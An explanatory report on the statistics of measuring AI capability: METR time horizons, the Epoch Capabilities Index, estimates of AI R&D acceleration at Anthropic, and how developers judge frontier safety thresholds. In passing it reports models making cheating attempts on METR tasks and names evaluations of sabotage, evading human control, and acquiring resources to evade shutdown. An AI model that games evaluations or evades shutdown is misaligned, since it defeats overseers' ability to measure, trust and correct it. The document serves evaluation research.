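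Because of this averaging, "80% success" could mean 80% on average across tasks of a given length, or 80% on a typical task of that length. Suppose that at some length a model always passes seven tasks out of ten and passes the other three a third of the time. Its average, or marginal, success rate is 80%, but it always passes a typical task, meaning one of middling difficulty. Its success rate on typical tasks would fall to 80% only at a greater length, so the 80% horizon for a typical task is longer than the marginal one.

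The two definitions can give very different horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1.2 for a single task, but the spread in difficulty flattens the average curve to a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then 3.8 hours for a typical task and 1.2 hours on the marginal definition. At 50%, the two definitions agree as long as the difficulties are spread symmetrically around their average. METR reports the marginal version, which is the relevant one for giving the model an arbitrary task of a given length, but it understates how reliable the model is on most tasks of that length.

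Nguyen and Fithian also dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They fitted a curve that could take any rising shape to 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability multiplies the horizon in that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

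This mostly affects older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, but there are so few tasks beyond 8 hours that another flat stretch there would be hard to detect.

METR's method may still measure ability quite well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted α directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled plot was almost identical to METR's chart. Their own time horizons matched METR's chart less closely. So a model's position on the scale seems fairly secure, and the weaker step is converting that position into minutes and hours.

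### Does the trend survive if the individual figures don't?

The METR author who admitted that the estimates are imprecise still defends the main finding, which is the speed of progress. METR's horizons range from a few seconds for GPT-2 to many hours for recent models, so an error of a factor of two in one of them is comparatively small. For example, if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 36% shorter than METR's estimate, the estimate is only about two-thirds of a doubling too high. METR found that horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, so that error equals less than three months of progress.

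Errors that all the models share mostly cancel out in a trend. METR estimates task lengths from people's successful attempts only, and allowing for the failures would make the estimates longer. Using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the estimates by about 25%, while hiring top engineers from AI laboratories to do the tasks would lower them. Each change would shift all the models' horizons in the same direction, so the doubling time wouldn't change much.

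An error that affects only long tasks would not cancel out, and such an error is a real possibility because most of the long tasks have no measured human times. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The trend also depends on the task suite, with a doubling time of 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1 and 165 days on the old tasks.

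Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a tiny, biased sample of its own peers, so the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. METR concedes much of the first objection. None of the tasks involves working with other people, few penalize mistakes, and all have answers that a program can mark. METR also found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Horizons can be very different outside software, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

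Witkin's second objection weakens the individual figures more than the trend. A group of unusually slow or fast people would shift all the horizons together, and would create a false trend only if their speed relative to typical people differed greatly between short and long tasks. But anyone who compares one model with a fixed threshold, say 40 hours, relies on the individual figure, and a robust trend doesn't make that figure more accurate. Even a perfectly measured horizon might not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks was only 46% in October 2026.

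### "At least 16 hours"

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That is why people quote the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". The number is roughly the longest horizon the suite can measure, not the lower end of a confidence interval.

The weakness of the evidence above 16 hours is easy to calculate. The 31 long tasks are all between 8 and 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, these are the expected pass rates for models with three different horizons:

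| 50% horizon | Pass rate on 8-hour tasks | Pass rate on 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 60% | 41% |
| 32 hours | 70% | 51% |
| 64 hours | 78% | 61% |

A model with a 32-hour horizon would pass about three more of the long tasks than a model with a 16-hour horizon, and one with a 64-hour horizon would pass only about six more. Chance in which tasks are in the suite produces a standard error of 9 percentage points, which could easily account for a difference of three tasks. Errors in the human completion times, most of which are estimates for tasks this long, add further uncertainty.

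The shape of the curve makes it worse. To see where a strong model starts to fail most of the time, an evaluator needs tasks on which it does fail most of the time. Mythos Preview had few or none, so the upper part of its curve was mostly an extrapolation from easier tasks. (For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate a month later depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.)

This doesn't matter much for a threshold well below 16 hours, and the result is decent evidence that Mythos Preview has passed such a threshold. For a threshold of 40 hours, the suite could not be used to establish whether the model had reached it.

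### The update of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks, and in October Nguyen and Fithian thought the suite would be difficult to extend much further. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on a suite with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR also added more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgement about AI research.

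Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

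The longer tasks address the most urgent problem, because they can show where strong models begin to fail. In principle, that makes it possible to put an upper limit on a horizon again, and it reduces the influence of failures on very short tasks. They do less to reduce the uncertainty in human times. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so a suite with longer tasks will probably have to rely largely on estimates. If those are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task estimated at 100 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 25 to 400 hours.

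The open-ended tasks address part of Witkin's criticism, but scores on tasks that need human judges also depend on the judges. No model produced a useful evaluation, so the evaluation-design task can't yet distinguish between the models.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) include a capability model called MCI and diagnostics for the time horizon in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

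## Can many benchmarks be combined into one capability scale?

Older models usually score near zero on a benchmark that separates this year's models, and future models will soon score near 100%. To track progress for longer, analysts combine benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the same logistic curve that converts a single benchmark's scores, but fits it to dozens of benchmarks at once.

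The join depends on models that have taken more than one of the benchmarks. Here is an invented case with two benchmarks and three models:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Z | not tested | 88% | 3.0 |

To fix the scale, we give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability level is then the log-odds of its score on that benchmark, which is 1.0 for X and 2.0 for Y. Y scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2.0. X is one unit below that difficulty and its log-odds on the hard benchmark are −2, so the slope there is 2. Z's score of 88% on the hard benchmark has log-odds of 2. Dividing by the slope puts Z one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, at 3.0. Nobody tested Z on the easy benchmark, but the curve predicts a score of 95%.

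Z's level depends on the other models' scores as well as its own. If Y had scored 91% instead of 88% on the easy benchmark, which Z never took, Y's level would be 2.3. The hard benchmark would then have a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 1.5, and Z's level would be 3.6, which is 0.6 higher.

The curves fit the example perfectly because it has five scores and five unknowns, but real data never fit perfectly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, from which to estimate 253 unknowns. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out any model with three or fewer scores, because a model with little overlap is hard to place. Since the fit estimates all the values together, a new result can move models that nobody has retested,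 and Epoch AI warns users of the index to expect small shifts of this kind.

### When only one or two benchmarks still separate the models

Suppose a new model scores 98% on nine benchmarks and 50% on a tenth, all with the same slope. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence on the model's estimated level is proportional to the square of the curve's steepness at that score. At 98% the curve is 8% as steep as at 50%, so each of the nine has less than 1% of the influence of the tenth, and the tenth determines about 95% of the estimate. Epoch's current method expects less scatter near the ends of the curve and so gives high scores more weight, but the tenth benchmark would still account for 59%. An index built from ten benchmarks would then depend mostly on one. (Epoch's rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90% would keep this model off the index altogether.)

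The curve for the last unsaturated benchmark also tends to be the least certain, because few models have done well on it. Two successive models that score 50% and 88% on it are one unit apart on the capability scale if the curve's slope is 2, but two units apart if the slope is 1. An analyst who used a slope of 1 when the true slope was 2 would report twice the actual progress.

Ho and colleagues show this uncertainty with an error bar for each model. The bar's length is how far the model's capability can move from the best estimate before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. If a model's scores are all close to 0% or 100%, its bar is long, because even a large move barely worsens the fit. The bars are useful as a warning, but the 5% isn't tied to any probability, so readers can't treat a bar as a 95% interval or use it to calculate the chance that a model is above a capability threshold.

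The overall trend is more reliable than the individual levels. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times on random selections of the benchmarks. In 95% of the fits, the best models progressed by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the data were used. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark also changed little. But random selections from the same collection keep roughly the same mix of subjects, so the refits can't show how the trend would change if the whole collection leaned towards, for example, mathematics.

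### One number for many skills

The ECI gives each model one capability level, although models have different strengths. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single number accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average, which is quite good for such a crude assumption. The prediction errors tend to differ by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for separate dimensions in nearly the same data and found that two explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

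A model's place on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If Epoch adds several hard coding benchmarks, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise relative to the others. The weighting is also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without changing any of the questions.

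Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, adjusted to the same level as the general one. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. The cybersecurity index is more relevant than the general one to a threshold that concerns hacking. But Epoch requires only two benchmarks in a domain, so a specialised index may be based on much less data.

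Developers might also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results developers had publicised with the rest. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. This suggests that such training had little effect on the average model in their data, but it could still have affected individual models. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of openly available models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

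### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve is symmetric, so it treats a rise from 12% to 27% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Benchmark scores need not follow such a curve. On a benchmark with many easy items and a few very hard ones, scores would rise quickly and then slow down long before they reached 100%.

Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It predicted scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the two shapes can give different estimates of how fast progress is changing. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 70% and 90% on one benchmark. On the straight line, the two yearly gains are equal. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the first gain is 0.85 units and the second is 1.35, so progress is 1.6 times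 as fast in the second year.

Guessing and faulty items make a curve lopsided in a more ordinary way, and an evaluator who knows the floor and the ceiling can correct for them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does so for WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, by rescaling each score before fitting the curve:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(ceiling − guessing rate)

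Benchmark scores can be rescaled so that the guessing rate becomes 0% and the ceiling becomes 100%, with scores below the guessing rate counted as zero. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 90%, a raw score of 80% becomes about 85%. This works only if the guessing rate and ceiling are known, and for most benchmarks nobody has measured the ceiling.

### Is a point worth the same everywhere on the scale?

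The unit of the ECI is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could just as well have used 0 and 1. This is no more of a problem than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stretching or shifting the scale changes every slope by the same factor, so the choice of unit doesn't affect whether a claim that progress has doubled in speed is true.

The harder problem is whether equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of capability. Epoch says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that this equality comes from the assumed curve and not from the data. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but hardly anything about the distances between them. An analyst could then stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, adjust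 the curves to match, and fit the data as well as before. IQ has the same weakness. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because the designers of IQ tests decided that scores should follow a bell curve.

Time horizons have meaningful units, but the units don't determine how much capability an hour represents. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were about 5 hours and 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, the step between them would be bigger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, which seems more sensible but is also a choice.

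The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to accelerate. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose the best model's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 150 in the next, and that 130 corresponds to a horizon of one hour. Progress is steady on the index, but the same scores correspond to horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, so the second year's gain in hours is four times the first year's.

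A sudden bend is more robust to a change of scale than a gradual one. If progress doubles in speed from one month to the next on one scale, it will also do so on any other scale that is a smooth function of the first. But a kink in the scale itself could produce a false bend, at a point where one set of benchmarks replaces another and the fit gets the new set's slopes wrong. This is a realistic worry for 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared along with many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which such models are good at. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data date from 2024 or later. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the current models, so new kinds of model and new kinds of test will often arrive together.

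Epoch justifies the ECI mostly on practical grounds, since it allows comparisons between models that never took the same test and over periods in which any single benchmark would have saturated. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch includes its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they flatter the developer. It also checks findings about the speed of progress against other measures. The 2024 acceleration appeared in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons as well as in the ECI, but not in WeirdML. These checks help, but less than they would if the measures were fully independent, because most of the measures moved to harder reasoning tasks at about the same time. The ECI is a good way to rank models and a reasonable way to follow a trend, but it is weak evidence for claims such as "this model is twice as far ahead as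 the last one was".

### Measuring an acceleration

The usual method fits two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the best models' levels over time and divides the second slope by the first. Ho and colleagues estimated the breakpoint from the data and found one in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95.

They also tested the method on simulated data. When every model's progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This happens because the breakpoint can fall anywhere in the record, so the method fits it to bends that arose by chance. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study,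 not to prove them.

Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, uses Epoch's method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks. It first appeared in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. That version set the wrong one of two releases named Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which Anthropic corrected in the next card. This error in the unit doesn't affect a ratio of slopes, but the choice of breakpoint does, and Anthropic's ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where it put the break.

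Invented numbers show how the range can be so wide. Let an index rise by one point a month for 22 months and then by 8 points in the last two, because of one outstanding model. Draw one line from the start to the breakpoint and another from there to the last model:

| Breakpoint | Points a month before | Points a month after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Month 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
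| Month 22 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A late breakpoint leaves little data after it, so one model's result, including its measurement error, can determine the second slope. But if the acceleration is real, a late breakpoint also gives the earliest warning of it. Nobody could tell from Mythos Preview's release alone whether the pace had changed lastingly or there had been one large step. Results from a few more months of model releases would help more than a more sophisticated fit.

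### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had access to those later models when it studied the company from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

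METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, so those choices add uncertainty that the confidence interval doesn't cover. Neither range accounts for the assumptions built into the index, such as the shape of the curve.

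The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would matter because the ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. For example, if Anthropic's index now rises by 23 points a year (an invented figure), the ratio is 1.9 with an old rate of 12 points but 1.4 with an old rate of 16. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Naam, a writer who has criticised several charts of AI progress, similarly attributes much of the public acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

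METR based its overall conclusion on the interviews and other internal evidence as well as the index. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader ones. Its staff disagreed about the estimate, though most of those on the project accepted it.

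They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. As Naam notes, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The slope of an index measures only how fast scores rise, so settling this dispute requires other evidence.

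Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing material in general terms. It warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted, he said that details of the cause were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

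The public case for a doubling therefore consists of an index that outsiders can't recompute and the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence. METR has a good record of publishing doubts about its own numbers, which gives it some credibility. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

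According to METR, the estimate would be too low if progress had sped up again very recently, or if the index understated gains in real work, as METR thinks it sometimes has. It would be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow, or if the gains were mostly confined to tasks that a program can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the levels of the most recent models, which determine the second slope, are the least certain.

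### Converting one scale into another

An index number means little to most people, so analysts often translate it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85. GPT-5 has a capability level of 2.65 on their scale, for which the formula gives 181 minutes. This is between METR's estimates of 138 minutes from its old task suite and 214 minutes from its new one. Single benchmarks usually had a lower R², with a median of 0.62 among those with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues caution that very high correlations are easy to get with so few.

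The same caution applies to an even closer fit by Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, he read the AECI values off Anthropic's published plot and fitted METR's time horizons to them. For the 50% horizon, R² was above 0.99. He then used the line to predict horizons for two models that METR had not yet measured:

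| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

Barry warned that METR could not be expected to confirm horizons this long with the tasks it had. METR later reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, which fits the prediction but would also fit 20 hours or 100. The 80% horizon is a fairer test because it was within METR's range. Naam's reproduction of METR's chart puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours, roughly a quarter below the prediction. That is fairly close for a forecast, but the error is larger than an R² near 1 might suggest.

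R² measures how well a line fits the data it was drawn through. Time horizons span such a wide range that even a rough line through them will have a high R². Both quantities also rise steadily over time, as almost any two measures of AI progress would, and this raises R² too. Predictions beyond the last measured model depend on whether the line stays straight and how steep it is. If 5 index points double the horizon, a model 10 points above the last one has 4 times its horizon. If the true figure is 6 points, it has 3.2 times, and if it is 4 points, it has 5.7 times.

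The line may not stay straight. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch among short tasks, and there could be an undetected one among long tasks. Errors in the human times have also probably inflated the horizons at the top of the fit, which would inflate the line's predictions too. So the 40.3 hours is best read as an extrapolation of the old trend to Mythos Preview, and it adds no evidence that the model can do 40-hour tasks.

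### Correcting for noise in the capability estimates

Analysts can also go wrong by treating noisy capability levels as exact. Random errors spread the estimates out more than the true levels, which makes any relationship with another quantity look flatter than it is. This matters for Zhu's price index, which uses estimated capability to work out how much of the trend in AI prices comes from models getting better. If noise makes the link between capability and price look weaker than it is, the index will understate that contribution.

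Regression calibration is a standard remedy. Before relating capability to price, the analyst replaces each estimated level with the best guess of the true level behind it:

best guess = average level + λ × (estimated level − average level)

λ = (variance of the true levels)/(variance of the true levels + squared standard error)

Suppose the true levels of a group of models average 130 index points with a standard deviation of 10, and each estimate has a standard error of 5. Then λ is 100/125, or 0.8, and an estimate of 150 becomes 146. If one point of capability really adds 5% to the price, an analysis of the raw estimates would find only 4%, and an analysis of the adjusted ones would recover the 5%. (SIMEX, which METR used for errors in human times, is another remedy for the same problem.)

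Saturation makes the correction larger. With a standard error of 10, λ falls to 0.5 and the estimate of 150 becomes 140. The corrected estimates are right on average across the group, which is enough for a price index. But the correction would be a poor rule for deciding whether a new frontier model has reached a threshold, because such a model isn't a random member of the group and there is no good reason to move its estimate halfway to the average. A prior based on the model's immediate predecessors would make more sense. Regression calibration also doesn't remove biases such as contamination.

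### Converted horizons and real work

Naam compared horizons converted from the index with records of how well AI does on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. Models succeeded 80% of the time on work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the models' tools. The converted horizons were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

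Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if experts are ten times faster, a gap of about three to four times remains. Much company work is also messier than METR's tasks.

The ratios look more extreme than the differences in success rates, because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. If they fall at the rate METR found for Opus 4.6, a 33-fold gap means a model would pass about 33% of the 9-hour tasks instead of the predicted 80%. That is still a serious error for anyone who planned to rely on the model.

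Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If real work were harder only by a constant factor, the converted horizons would be too long but would still double at the right speed. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, and researchers may hand over harder or vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the converted horizons were supposed to describe this kind of work, and so far the direct measurements don't support them.

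## How do developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed?

Because developers write capability thresholds in words, comparing a benchmark score with a threshold takes several steps. A developer interprets the words, describes how the harm could happen (the threat model), chooses tasks that stand in for the dangerous work (the proxy tasks), scores the model on them and decides what the scores mean. Converting a score into a capability level is only one of these steps, and often not the one that determines whether the developer decides the threshold has been crossed.

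### From a sentence to a verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

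The same test results can put a model above or below CB-2, depending on how the developer interprets "significantly help". Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already meet the threshold, because they make the teams it describes more productive in general. Anthropic instead read it as requiring a major step change, like the one constant access to a world-leading expert would bring, and concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. It said it would probably revise the wording.

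The threat model involved more judgement. Anthropic assumed that the danger lies in long projects with many difficult steps that often fail, so it tested help with whole projects more than answers to single questions. It measured that help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. It then used several kinds of proxy task:

| Proxy task | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of knowledge relevant to known weapons | Strong on all but one, on which it did worse than two older Claude models |
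| Specialists probe the model and compare it with human experts | Good at combining published work, poor at new approaches and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones |
| Biology PhDs construct a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | Every plan had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones |
| Modelling and designing biological sequences | The first model to nearly match leading experts |

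The model's near-expert sequence design suggests that it is close to CB-2, but its failed plans suggest that it is well below. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak scientific judgement and concluded that it had not reached CB-2. The company did not use a formula to weigh the results. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after reading the specialists' findings and internal comments on them.

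The planning trial is probably the best of the four because it comes closest to the harm the threshold describes. But its result also depends on the participants and the time they had, so a more skilled or more patient group might have got further with the same model.

### Do any of the frameworks fix a score?

The most influential frameworks have been Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. All three address similar topics.

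| Framework | Areas with thresholds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | AI compresses two years of AI progress into one |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" self-improvement: like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
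| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research, and (more tentatively) evading human control | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

None of the three developers defines a threshold as a benchmark score. The numbers that do appear describe real-world effects. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a fivefold speedup sustained for several months, with a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

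Developers have good reasons to avoid fixed scores. A benchmark can leak into training data or turn out to have faulty items, and a developer can't easily write a test in advance for an ability that no model has yet. But without a fixed score, the developer decides where the threshold lies on the scale, sometimes after seeing the results, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic has also moved away from simple verdicts. Earlier versions of its policy led it to describe particular tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out" evaluations for a threshold. Since February 2026 it has emphasized the overall level of risk more, though it must still state which thresholds its models have crossed. If it already has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may examine the crossing in less detail.

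Developers can also restrict a release for reasons other than a crossed threshold. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills, and said its policy had not required this.

### Irregular's rule

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, proposes a more mechanical way to convert scores into a capability level. The evaluator sorts tasks into difficulty levels, runs the model on each task several times and plots the success rate at each level. The curve normally starts near 100% on the easy levels and falls to almost zero on the hardest. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate.

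On the logistic curve, the 10% point lies at

D = C + ln(0.9/0.1)/α ≈ C + 2.2/α

With a slope of 2, the difficulty at which a model succeeds 10% of the time is 1.1 units above the level at which it succeeds half the time. Irregular describes the crossing point as the difficulty at which a model has a reasonable ability to solve the tasks, and leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as reasonable. A low success rate makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that fails a task once tends to keep failing it.

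Applying the rule requires tasks that the model nearly always fails. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which puts the 10% horizon at about 470 hours. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. Measuring low success rates also takes many attempts. If the true success rate is 10%, a model has a 12% chance of failing all of 20 independent attempts.

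Irregular combines the capability levels with a threat model, which is where its method differs most from a general index. Each threat can have several routes, and each route requires a minimum level in every skill it uses. Suppose an attack on a company's network is possible with level 3 at deceptive emails and level 2 at moving between computers, or with level 4 at exploiting software flaws alone. These are two invented models:

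| Model | Deceptive emails | Moving between computers | Exploiting flaws | Average | Can it carry out the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Model A has the higher average but lacks a complete route, so a single capability index would rank the two models in the wrong order for this purpose. The method still requires judgement, because someone has to list the routes and set the minimum for each skill, and the result will omit any route that nobody thought of.

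### Why low scores are more useful than high ones

Evaluators usually choose proxy tasks that a dangerous model would need to be able to do. For CB-1, Anthropic considers it necessary that a model can combine published knowledge and give the guidance of a typical expert. A model that can't do this is below the threshold, but this ability alone isn't sufficient to cross it, because a real attempt also depends on materials, practical constraints and laboratory skills that people learn only by doing.

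Some invented probabilities show how much each kind of result is worth. The evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold:

| Result | Chance of it if the model is above | Chance of it if the model is below | Probability of being above, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, good elicitation | 2% | 80% | 1% |
| Low score, poor elicitation | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| High score on a test that few weaker models pass | 98% | 20% | 68% |
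| High score on a saturated test | 98% | 90% | 32% |

A low score supports a rule-out claim only if a model above the threshold would hardly ever get one, so good elicitation, meaning drawing out the model's best performance, is very important. For its automated weapons tests, Anthropic included a version of Mythos Preview without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, gave it tools, and reported the highest score from several stages of training. Picking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upwards, which makes a mistaken rule-out less likely.

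Nearly every recent model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, so the saturated score only moves the estimate from 30% to 32%. The score can't rule the capability out, and by itself it is poor evidence that the model could cause harm outside the test.

### A rule-out claim that had room to work

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 is an example of a claim that rests on a low score. METR assessed whether this model, or others that OpenAI might build over the following six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or survive on its own by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

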